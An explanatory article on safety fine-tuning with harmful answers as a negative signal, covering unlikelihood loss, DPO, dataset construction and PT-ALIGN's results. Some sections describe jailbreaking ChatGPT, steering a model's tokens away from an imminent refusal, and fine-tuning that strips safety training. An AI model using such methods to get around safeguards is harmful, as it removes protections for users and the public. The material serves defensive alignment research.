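# Using harmful answers as a negative training signal for language model safety

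## What it means to train against harmful answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, which leaves it able to explain chemistry but also to write threats, scams and instructions for violence. They then train it further to decline requests for such harmful text. In much of this safety training, the developer pairs a dangerous request with a refusal and adjusts the model until refusals become likely. A second approach also uses a harmful reply to the request, and trains the model to make that reply less likely. Researchers have called versions of this approach negative training, unlikelihood training, unlearning and preference optimisation.

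Here, a safe answer is a refusal or harmless reply to a harmful request, and a harmful answer is a reply that carries the request out. Because of how a model assigns probabilities, it is not obvious that harmful answers add anything to training on safe ones. Researchers ran most of the direct comparisons between 2023 and 2025, on open models (which anyone can download) with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The leading commercial systems are much larger.

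### From tokens to answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the earlier tokens. Nguyen (2021) derives this from the chain rule of probability in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Because these products shrink so quickly, researchers usually work with logarithms.

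Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of a target answer, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient is a list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and a gradient step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the step as Δθ = −η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. To compute the loss for each token, the training software feeds the model the earlier tokens of the target answer, even if the model would have written something else.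 SFT on safe answers therefore consists of many small steps that make each token of a refusal more likely, given the tokens before it.

### The penalty already present in safe-only training

Suppose a model can give only three replies to a dangerous request: a harmful answer with probability 0.6, a refusal with probability 0.3 and nonsense with probability 0.1. If training raises the probability of a refusal to 0.9, the other two probabilities must add up to 0.1. The probability of the harmful answer therefore falls from 0.6 to at most 0.1, even though training did not penalise it.

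Under the softmax, the slope of the SFT loss with respect to a reply's score is the reply's current probability, minus one if the reply is the target. With the refusal as target, the slopes are 0.6 for the harmful answer, −0.7 for the refusal and 0.1 for the nonsense. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 subtracts these slopes from the scores, so the refusal's score rises and each unwanted reply's score falls in proportion to its probability. The table gives the probabilities after this step and after two others of the same size.

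| | Harmful answer | Refusal | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After an SFT step on the refusal | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| After a reversed step on the harmful answer | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| After an SFT step on the harmful answer | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In this example, the indirect penalty, a step towards the refusal, lowers the probability of the harmful answer to 0.32. The direct penalty, a step against the harmful answer, leaves it at 0.44 and also makes nonsense more likely. An argument for direct penalties therefore has to rely on factors the example leaves out.

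All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, and Ren and Sutherland found that a training step that raises the probability of one answer also raises that of similar answers. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) saw a strong form of this effect in *ORPO*, when they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred replies from a public dataset of paired replies. The rejected replies became more likely along with the preferred ones, although the model was never trained on them, and some ended up more likely than the preferred replies. Both can rise even though probabilities sum to one, because the two kinds of reply together make up a tiny share of all possible text and can gain probability from text that does not look like a reply at all. The effect is probably weaker between a flat refusal and a set of dangerous instructions, which share little wording, than between two conversational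 replies of which one is somewhat worse.

The example also treats an answer as a single choice, but a model makes hundreds of choices in a row, one for each token. SFT on a refusal trains the model's predictions of the tokens in that refusal. Its loss has no term for what the model should do after the first sentence of a harmful answer, whether that sentence was sampled by chance or inserted by an attacker. A penalty on the harmful answer's tokens applies at the positions after that first sentence.

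The indirect penalty also weakens as the refusal becomes more likely. When the refusal reaches a probability of 0.99, the pushes on all other replies add up to only 0.01. Yet one harmful answer in every few hundred replies may still be too many for a system with millions of users. Several direct penalties also fade, some by design, so the weakness of the indirect penalty is an argument for particular direct penalties more than for direct penalties in general.

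### Four uses of a harmful answer

A developer can discard harmful answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure, rejection sampling, in which the developer generates several replies to each request, scores them with a reward model (a model trained to rate replies), and runs SFT on the best ones. The model is not trained on the discarded answers, so the developer relies on the indirect penalty alone.

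Alternatively, the developer can penalise the harmful answer by adding a term to the loss that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. One such term is the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token. Gradient ascent is cruder and reverses the SFT step, as in the third row of the table. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

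Mistake analysis trains a model to criticise a harmful answer. The answer is placed in the model's input, and the model is trained with SFT on an explanation of what is wrong with it. The loss is computed only on the explanation. The hope is that a model that gets good at describing the fault will also commit it less often, but the loss doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested experimentally.

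In recovery, the developer starts the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer and runs SFT on a continuation that breaks off and refuses. This provides a training signal at positions where the answer has already gone wrong, which ordinary refusals don't provide.

Only penalising reverses the direction of training, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the harmful answer. Discarding, criticising and recovering all use the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss. Discarding leaves the harmful text out, criticising puts it in the input, and recovering puts it at the start of the reply.

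### The same text as a target

SFT raises the probability of whatever text is used as the target. The last row of the table shows what happens when that text is the harmful answer, and real models behave the same way. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight safety-trained chat models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then asked each model 200 questions from three categories of harm that the training pairs did not cover. The models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before fine-tuning, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had been safety-trained on about 100,000 examples, but fine-tuning on 50 pairs raised its violation rate from 0% to 93%. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell only from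 55.8 to 55.1. The pairs were all in English, but the same model's violation rate on Chinese translations of the questions rose from 19.5% to 98.5%.

Those models are now old, but newer ones are also vulnerable to tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and attack, it searched 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. It measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates a reply from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness. For every model, including five variants with published defences built in, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The most severe attack was usually a form of fine-tuning on entirely harmful data.

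Anyone who trains against harmful answers keeps a dataset that would undo the training if someone trained the model to produce those answers instead. Labelling errors matter for the same reason. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a poor answer marked as preferred gains probability at the expense of good ones, and treats this as a worse error than a good answer marked as rejected. Some methods deliberately train the model to produce rejected answers first. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), tests a recipe that runs SFT on both preferred and rejected answers before applying DPO. The recipe improved the final replies, but Ren warns that DPO may not reliably cancel the effects of the SFT stage, and considers the recipe generally safe only when the rejected answer is just slightly worse than the preferred one.

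### Measures

The most common measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, often disguised, to which a model gives a harmful answer. The rate depends on the method used to decide which answers are harmful. Yang and colleagues filtered replies by rule and then read the remainder themselves. *HARC* (2026), a paper on defences, uses another language model to classify whether each reply complies with the harmful intent, which is now common practice. Rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and comparisons within one paper are more reliable.

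A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Tests for over-refusal detect this problem by measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A typical test question is how to kill a frozen computer process.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 25 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. If a model's perplexity on ordinary text rises after negative training, the training has damaged its general language ability. Unchanged perplexity is weaker evidence that this ability is intact. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) observes that two models with the same perplexity can write text of very different quality.

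Several methods also measure how far training has moved the model. They keep a frozen copy from before that training, called the reference model (for DPO, typically the SFT model), and compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the same answer. If the reference model assigns a harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the model in training assigns it 0.32, the ratio is 0.53, and the logarithm of that ratio enters the loss.

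### Early history

Training on unwanted text began with chatbots that were rude or dull. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) listed 500 malicious sentences, searched for inputs that made a dialogue model likely to produce them, and took gradient steps to make them less likely. On a dataset of technical-support chats, the share of listed sentences that their search could still trigger fell from 16.4% to zero. The training also worked on similar sentences outside the list, where the share fell from 12.6% to 2%, and perplexity rose only from 59.5 to 60.4. He and Glass also met two problems that recurred in later work. The model kept its abilities only if they mixed in ordinary training, and the penalty also applied to common words such as "you" and "are", which they had to exempt.

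Later in 2019, Welleck and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss to address a different fault, repetition. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the loss reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 52.3% to 1.3%, compared with 0.6% in human text. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) then extended the loss to replies that contradict what a speaker has already said.

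Safety became a main focus again in 2022, when Adolphs, Gao and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot on safe and unsafe remarks in *The Cringe Loss*. Their loss contrasts each unwanted token with a likely alternative from the model's own predictions. Given toxic prompts, the original chatbot replied safely 59.4% of the time. The rate was 86.7% with unlikelihood training and 99.9% with their method after a second round of training on the chatbot's newly labelled replies. The same classifier labelled those replies and produced the scores, which inflates the 99.9% figure, although the method also did better when scored by a separate toxicity detector. In this work, "unsafe" still meant offensive conversation. From 2023, as assistants that follow instructions came into wide use, researchers turned to replies that carry out dangerous requests. DPO, published that year, gave them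 a standard way to train on a safe and a harmful answer as a pair.

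## Collecting harmful answers to learn from

To penalise harmful answers, or train a model to criticise them, developers need examples of such answers, each paired with a request. Most methods also need a safe answer to the same request. Researchers usually have a language model write both kinds of answer, so they must decide which model to use, how to make it produce harmful text and how to check the result.

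### Human-labelled answers from models without safety training

Harmful answers are easiest to get from a model that nobody has trained to refuse. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used three versions of Alpaca, a family of Llama models trained to follow instructions on 52,000 general examples, with no safety training. Language models also wrote most of the requests. For each request, the team generated one answer at the default settings and ten more with more randomness, then kept answers that were well formed and different from one another. The dataset contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs covering 44,600 requests.

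Twenty-eight annotators, with AI assistance, labelled each pair as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm is lasting and affects whole groups. When comparing two answers to the same request, they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that they would not rate a dangerous answer as more harmless because it was useful.

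The dataset is still in use. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains Alpaca-7B on a version with 10,000 examples. But Alpaca is an old and weak model, and its harmful answers may not resemble those a current model would give.

### Errors in the labels

A preference label only ranks two answers. If both are harmful, the less harmful one still becomes the preferred answer, and training then favours it. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 47.08% of pairs in an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF consisted of two unsafe answers. Only 37.24% had one safe and one unsafe answer, the kind of pair that safety training needs, and the remaining 15.68% had two safe ones. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of preference data, reports that 45% of the preferred answers in a sister dataset, BeaverTails, were harmful.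 The two datasets have the same number of answers and the same number of comparisons, so the two figures probably describe the same labels. The estimate also depends on how harm is judged. When Duan and colleagues used an automatic classifier instead of the human labels, it flagged only 8% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as harmful, but 34% of those in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, another common source of human preferences.

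Duan and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the answers humans labelled as harmful, discard the preferred ones and let the model generate replacements. They argue that people identify bad answers more reliably than good ones, and cite psychological research on negativity bias. The agreement rates in *BeaverTails* (2023) are a good argument for labelling answers one at a time. Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a single answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, where chance would give 50%. This does not show that "unsafe" labels are more reliable than "safe" ones, because the 81.68% covers both labels. A developer could also remove much of the noise by keeping only pairs with one safe and one unsafe label, but would lose more than 60% of the data.

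The harmful answers also have labelling errors. The classifier flagged only 46.65% of the answers that humans had labelled unsafe, barely more than the 40.71% it flagged across the whole dataset. Either the classifier is poor or many of the labels are wrong. Duan and colleagues list the unexamined noise in harmful answers as a limitation.

They also tested the argument by training Alpaca-7B with DPO and using a reward model to score the harmfulness of its replies, with lower scores being better. The score fell from 1.36 to −1.02 after training on about 14,000 human-labelled pairs, and to −2.97 when the model's own generated answers replaced the preferred ones. However, the second dataset had 168,000 answers and the first only 28,000, and DPO on the full human-labelled training set, noise included, reached −3.16. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of cleaner safe answers from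 the benefit of more data.

### Answers elicited from another model

A developer can also take harmful answers from a more capable commercial model, if there is a way past its safety training. Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, built the HarmfulQA dataset entirely from ChatGPT's output. They asked it for ten topics, ten subtopics of each and twenty harmful questions per subtopic. ChatGPT did not produce twenty questions for two subtopics, chemistry and political philosophy, in ten attempts, which left 1,960 questions.

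For each question, ChatGPT then wrote up to five conversations, playing both a person who tries to extract the harmful information bit by bit and an assistant that stays harmless. This produced 9,536 safe conversations of about seven turns each. Bhardwaj and Poria then used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, to have ChatGPT replace the assistant's replies with harmful ones. This gave them 7,356 harmful conversations, each paired with a safe one, without human labelling.

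The weakness of this approach is that the source model's refusals shape the dataset. For every 100 safe conversations, there were 96 harmful ones in philosophy and ethics, but only about 51 in science and technology and 43 in health and medicine. Some of the gap may come from formatting, since Bhardwaj and Poria kept only conversations that followed their template. Even so, the dataset has relatively few harmful conversations in subjects where a harmful answer could do serious physical damage.

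### Answers the model writes itself

A model can write the data for its own safety training. Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, did this for PT-ALIGN, a method that trains on safe answers and applies an unlikelihood penalty to harmful ones. They started with ten areas of harm, such as fraud and privacy violation. The model divided each area into topics and wrote requests for each topic, and software removed duplicates and poor requests. A person then wrote the beginning of two sets of rules, one for safe answers and one for harmful answers, and the model completed both. Given these rules and a few worked examples, the model wrote a safe answer and a harmful answer to each request.

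The process produced 16,020 triplets, each containing a request, a safe answer and a harmful answer, from fewer than 50 human annotations. It relied partly on an outside model, Google's Gemini, which wrote the worked examples with its safety settings adjusted. Before training, Xu and colleagues removed the rules and examples so that the model learned to respond to the request alone.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, induced harmful answers more simply, by adding words that asked for harmful content. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to 47.2% of harmful requests without the added words and to between 55.9% and 72.2% with them, depending on where those words were placed and how often they appeared.

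A model's own mistakes may be better training material than someone else's, at least for some penalties. Under the unlikelihood loss, the push on a token's score equals the token's current probability, so an answer the model would almost never write has almost no effect on training. Chen and colleagues tested the idea with a different method, mistake analysis, which trains a model on explanations of harmful answers. On 1,523 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca replied harmlessly 72.4% of the time after training on explanations of its own answers, 71.0% after training on explanations of answers from the dataset, and 71.2% after training on both.

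The difference of 1.4 percentage points is about 21 replies and could easily be due to chance. The two sets of answers may also be similar, since the dataset's probably came from an Alpaca model too. Chen and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for ChatGLM-6B, a bilingual model that already had safety training. On requests containing misleading instructions meant to override the original ones, it replied harmlessly 85.3% of the time after training on its own mistakes and 82.4% after training on the dataset's answers. But there were only 136 such requests, so the gap is about four replies. They also ran two other training methods on Alpaca for comparison, and using the model's own mistakes improved one by 1.0 point and worsened the other by 1.3. Self-written answers therefore seem to work about as well as those in a labelled dataset, which matters mainly because they are cheaper.

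A model's mistakes change during training, so Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, collected new answers throughout. Their method, NEAT, gives the model a negative prompt, which tells it to be harmful and misleading. A variant also uses a positive prompt that asks for the opposite. A reward model scores the new answers together with those already in the dataset. The model is then trained to imitate the best answer, is penalised for the worst, and learns to rank the others by score.

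Qiao and colleagues developed NEAT because they found too little contrast in existing data. When they scored the HH dataset with a reward model, only about 25% of pairs differed by more than 1.0 point, and fewer than 0.5% by more than 5.0. NEAT raised the average reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies to −3.43, compared with −4.05 for DPO and −3.91 for a method that ranks answers without negative prompts. Adding positive prompts brought a larger gain, to −2.56. These results are weak evidence about safety, because the evaluation relied on reward scores and another model's judgments of 30 samples, and did not test harmful requests. The negative answers may not be especially dangerous either. Their example is a rude, false reply to a question about whether hats keep people warm.

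### When the model refuses to write them

It is easy to get Alpaca to write harmful answers because it has no safety training. Well-trained models usually refuse, even when the purpose is to make a model safer. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) addresses this by using attack techniques to generate data. Its own technique monitors the model's token probabilities as it writes and steers the text elsewhere when they suggest a refusal is coming. It requires no additional training or second model.

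The table shows how often models gave harmful answers before and after inducement. The figures from Chae and colleagues are averages over four sets of harmful requests and four automatic judges, so they can't be compared directly with the Alpaca figure.

| Model | Study | Harmful answers when asked plainly | Harmful answers when induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Chen and colleagues | 47.2% | 72.2% |
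| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chae and colleagues | 26.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chae and colleagues | 4.7% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chae and colleagues | 2.2% | 61.0% |

Chae and colleagues turned these answers into training data by pairing each one with the model's ordinary refusal of the same request. They then used a safety classifier to remove every pair in which the refusal was not safe or the induced answer was not harmful. This prevents pairs with two unsafe answers, to the extent that the classifier is accurate. They took the requests from the HH dataset and trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

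On four sets of harmful requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from about 37% to 7.6% for an Alpaca model and from 35.4% to 16.9% for Mistral. Scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The results depended heavily on the quality of the harmful answers. Data from a rival attack technique, which tends to produce cut-off or ungrammatical text, reduced Alpaca's rate to 10.5% but raised Mistral's to 41.2%.

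Chae and colleagues did not train the Llama and Qwen models, because the models' existing safety training left little room for improvement. The experiment shows that attack techniques can extract harmful answers from models that normally refuse, and that training on these answers can improve models that often comply. It did not test whether the data would help the models that refuse most reliably.

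### Extreme answers and near misses

A developer who can generate harmful answers must also decide how harmful they should be. Xu and colleagues argue for extremes. They point out that the two answers in an ordinary preference pair are often equally safe or unsafe, and in their example both are harmless. They used a model to convert each answer into a vector representing its meaning, then measured the cosine distance between the two vectors in each pair, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for unrelated ones. The average distance was 0.38 for the PT-ALIGN pairs and 0.28 for ordinary preference pairs.

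This confirms that the PT-ALIGN pairs differ more in content, but cosine distance does not measure harm or show that the greater difference makes a model safer. Xu and colleagues compare training on the two kinds of data only through training loss curves, and they give no safety score for a model trained on ordinary pairs. A lower or smoother loss may simply mean that the pairs are easier to tell apart.

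Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that models learn more from near misses, which are plausible but wrong answers. Their method, Likra, trains two small add-ons to the same model, one on correct answers and one on wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, it scores each option by taking its log-likelihood under the first add-on and subtracting its log-likelihood under the second, then picks the option with the highest score. On school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60% before training, 66% after SFT on correct answers and 81% with Likra. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. Likra also did better than SFT on a test of choosing how a text continues.

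Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers for the science questions. Wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by answers to other science questions. Unrelated text worked least well but still brought accuracy to about 70%, above SFT. Their analysis suggests that plausible wrong answers helped most because training on correct answers alone made irrelevant text less likely but hardly lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong answers.

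Applying this to safety takes some caution. Likra chooses between given answers and cannot easily write text, and its second add-on learns to make wrong answers more likely. It therefore has no equivalent of a penalty on a chatbot's own output. The tasks also did not involve harmful requests.

The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. Hamdan and Yuret's least useful examples were off-topic, while the extreme answers in PT-ALIGN are fluent replies to the request. An answer can be clearly harmful and still be one the model is likely to give. By Hamdan and Yuret's standard of plausibility, such an answer is closer to a near miss than to unrelated text, and it is also easier to label correctly. Borderline answers, such as a warning followed by partial instructions, might teach a finer distinction, but annotators are most likely to disagree about them.

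## Unlikelihood training

The unlikelihood loss is one of the simplest ways to penalize the harmful answers in a dataset of safe and harmful pairs. It adds one term to the ordinary training loss and needs no reference model or reward model. For each token of a harmful answer, that term is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model currently gives the token. A token with probability 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss, one with probability 0.60 adds 0.92, and one with probability 0.99 adds 4.6. The SFT loss, by contrast, is largest for the target tokens with the lowest probability.

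### How the penalty moves each token

The effect of a training step depends on the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score. The chain rule gives this slope as a product of two factors. One is the slope of −log(1 − p) with respect to p, which is 1/(1 − p). The other is the slope of p with respect to the score. Under the softmax, this is p(1 − p) for the unwanted token's own score and −p·p_j for the score of any other token j, where p_j is that token's probability. Multiplying the factors gives:

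- for the unwanted token, p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p;
- for any other token j, −p·p_j/(1 − p).

With a learning rate of 1, a gradient descent step lowers the unwanted token's score by its probability, p, and raises the score of every other token j by p·p_j/(1 − p), where p_j is that token's probability.

The fraction p_j/(1 − p) is token j's share of the probability outside the unwanted token. These shares add up to 1, so the upward pushes add up to p and balance the downward one. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), a paper on translating sentences into a formal language, proves in general that the sizes of the pushes add up to twice the penalised probability. The pushes therefore shrink as the unwanted token becomes less likely, which gives the loss a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks. An unwanted token with probability 0.01, for example, gets a downward push of only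 0.01.

As p approaches 1, the value of the loss goes to infinity, but the push on the scores stays finite and is never larger than the largest push SFT can produce. Some recent papers nonetheless describe the loss as unstable. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to the factor p/(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1 and appears in the push on other tokens. At p = 0.99 the factor is 99, but it multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which add up to only 0.01, so their pushes total 0.99. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model away from flawed reasoning, calls the loss "catastrophic" for tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as punctuation. Software can fail on these tokens when it tries to take the logarithm of zero, so *Pivot-SD* (2026), another paper on reasoning, keeps p slightly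 below 1.

The complaint about punctuation is still fair. The push is strongest where the model is most certain, which in fluent text is often at a comma or in the second half of a long word. When the penalized token has a probability of 0.99, another token with a probability of just 0.005 gets an upward push of about 0.5, because it holds half of the remaining probability. A penalty on the wrong token can therefore do damage even if the gradient doesn't explode.

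### The likeliest alternative gains most

Suppose a model's first token in response to a dangerous request will be "Sure" with probability 0.60, "Here" with 0.25, "I" with 0.10 or "Sorry" with 0.05. The harmful answer in the training data begins with "Sure". The penalty lowers the score of "Sure" by 0.60 and raises "Here" by 0.60 × 0.25/0.40 = 0.375, "I" by 0.15 and "Sorry" by 0.075. The table shows the probabilities after this step, after an SFT step with "Sorry" as the target, and after a step that combines the two, with the penalty multiplied by 0.4.

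| First token | Before | Push from the penalty | After the penalty | After SFT on "Sorry" | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Here | 0.25 | +0.375 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| I | 0.10 | +0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | +0.075 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The penalty raises the probability of "Here" the most, and "Here" also opens a compliant answer. "Sure" and "Here" together had a probability of 0.85 before the step and still have 0.80 after it. A second step would take "Here" to 0.54 and leave "Sorry" at 0.06. The penalty also increases the ratio of "Here" to "Sorry", from 5 to 1 at the start to nearly 7 to 1 after one step, because it gives a larger push to the token that is already more likely.

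This is why methods that use the unlikelihood loss train on a safe answer at the same time. The SFT term raises the score of the target token and lowers the scores of all others, including "Here". Whether the score of "Here" rises or falls overall then depends on the weight of the penalty. A formula that Welleck and colleagues derived for the combined loss implies that a token which is neither the target nor penalised gains when the weight times p/(1 − p) exceeds 1, where p is the probability of the unwanted token. With a weight of 1, this happens when p is above 0.5, so the score of "Here" would rise by 0.125. With a weight of 0.4, p must be above 0.71, so the score of "Here" would fall by 0.10.

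Training on the safe answer can only help where the safe and harmful answers share the same preceding text. The model predicts the first token from the request alone, so both losses act on the same probabilities there. Once the harmful answer has begun "Sure, here is", no safe answer in the data continues from those words. The penalty lowers the probability of the next harmful token, and most of that probability moves to the most likely alternatives, which will often be other ways of continuing the same harmful answer.

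### Choosing which tokens to penalise

A developer who knew every token that leads to a bad result could penalise them as a group. *Structural Automata* does this for its formal language. At each position, software checks the 32 most probable next tokens against the grammar, and the loss is −log(1 − m), where m is the combined probability of those that break it. Penalising one of these tokens then no longer raises the others. In the example, grouping "Sure" and "Here" would make m 0.85. The step would lower "Sure" by 0.60 and "Here" by 0.25, and raise "I" by 0.57 and "Sorry" by 0.28.

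Most words in a set of dangerous instructions are harmless in themselves. "Here", for example, is also a good first word for a recipe. Penalising every word is therefore crude, and an experiment on repetition in the original unlikelihood paper suggests that it may also be ineffective. Welleck and colleagues penalised tokens in text the model had written. Without the penalty, 42.9% of four-word sequences were repeats when the model always chose its most probable next token. Penalising only tokens in repeated phrases reduced the share to 13.0%, and penalising a random tenth of the tokens reduced it to 25.3%. When they penalised a random nine-tenths, the share was 43.4%, no better than without the penalty, and perplexity rose from 24.6 to 26.5.

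Researchers working on reasoning face the same difficulty, since a failed solution to a mathematics problem usually contains much correct algebra. *Pivot-SD* penalizes only a few selected tokens in a failed solution. *Negative Self-Distillation* also aims to separate real flaws from ordinary grammatical tokens. For harmful answers, the best-documented attempt is PT-ALIGN, which uses a much simpler rule.

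### PT-ALIGN

PT-ALIGN, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains on the triplets of request, safe answer and harmful answer that the model has written itself. Training goes through the following steps for each triplet:

1. The software feeds the model the request and the safe answer, and computes the SFT loss on the safe answer's tokens.
2. It feeds the model the request and the harmful answer, and compares the two answers from the start to find the first position at which they differ.
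3. It computes −log(1 − p) for each token of the harmful answer from that position onward.
4. It multiplies the result by 0.4, adds it to the SFT loss, and takes a gradient step on the sum.

The loss is −(1/N)[Σ log P(safe token) + 0.4 Σ log(1 − P(harmful token))], where 1/N averages over tokens and the second sum skips the shared opening. Xu and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, or roughly 130 steps. They froze the model's original parameters and trained only small matrices added to its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.

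Masking the penalty on the opening tokens that both answers share prevents it from directly conflicting with the SFT loss. If both answers begin with "You should", the SFT loss raises the probability of "You" while an unmasked penalty lowers it in the same context. At a penalty weight of 0.4, the two would balance at a probability of 1/1.4, or about 0.71, so the model could not become more confident than that in a good opening.

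The mask is less selective than Xu and colleagues' name for their method, "fine-grained" training, suggests. The penalty applies to every token from the first difference between the safe and harmful answers onward, including commas and common words. In one pair they print, the safe answer opens with an apology and the harmful one with "The", so the mask exempts no tokens. In 2019, He and Glass had already found that they needed to exempt common words and punctuation.

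### What PT-ALIGN's results support

Xu and colleagues compared four ways of training LLaMA2-13B, a base model without safety training, on the same data. SFT used only the safe answers, while DPO and KTO used both the safe and the harmful ones. KTO is related to DPO but needs a good-or-bad label for each answer instead of a pair. The harm score comes from a model that rates replies to harmful requests, and lower scores are safer. The other columns come from the HHH test (helpful, honest, harmless), in which the model being tested chooses the better of two given answers. The last four rows are variants of PT-ALIGN that Xu and colleagues ran to check the mask and the weight. They report only HHH results for these variants.

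| Training | Harm score | Harmless | Helpful | HHH overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 74.14% | 81.36% | 78.73% |
| DPO | 1.12 | 77.59% | 79.66% | 80.54% |
| KTO | 0.44 | 89.66% | 77.97% | 82.81% |
| SFT on safe answers | 0.43 | 98.28% | 76.27% | 83.26% |
| PT-ALIGN, weight 0.4 | 0.30 | 98.28% | 81.36% | 86.88% |
| PT-ALIGN without the mask | – | 96.55% | 77.97% | 82.81% |
| PT-ALIGN, weight 0.1 | – | 96.55% | 77.97% | 83.71% |
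| PT-ALIGN, weight 0.7 | – | 96.55% | 77.97% | 83.26% |
| PT-ALIGN, weight 1.0 | – | 94.83% | 76.27% | 82.81% |

Most of the safety gain came from training on the safe answers. SFT alone lowered the harm score by 1.78, and adding the penalty lowered it by another 0.13. The two methods tied on the harmless questions. SFT alone also had a lower harm score than Meta's safety-trained version of the model, which scored 0.52.

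The case for the penalty therefore rests largely on helpfulness. Xu and colleagues write that the helpful score drops significantly without the harmful answers, from 81.36% to 76.27%. But the HHH test is small. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it with about fifty comparisons in each of four categories. MERA's *ruHHH*, a Russian translation of three of these categories, has 59 helpful, 58 harmless and 61 honest questions, and the percentages in the table fit these numbers exactly. If the test had 59 helpful questions, PT-ALIGN answered 48 correctly and SFT answered 45.

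Three questions are too few to support the claim. Even if PT-ALIGN got three questions right that SFT got wrong, and the two had the same results on all the others, equally good models would produce a gap that large a quarter of the time. When Xu and colleagues changed the handful of worked examples used to generate the training data for another model, Alpaca-13B, its score in the test's "other" category fell from 83.72% to 76.74%, which is also a difference of three questions.

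The overall score is somewhat better evidence. The percentages imply 221 questions, of which PT-ALIGN answered 192 correctly and SFT 184. The eight-question gap could reflect a real difference, depending on how many questions each model got right that the other missed. But Xu and colleagues tried four weights, found that 0.4 scored best on the HHH test, and used that weight to compare PT-ALIGN with SFT on the same test. This favours PT-ALIGN, since the best of several similar runs will tend to look good by luck.

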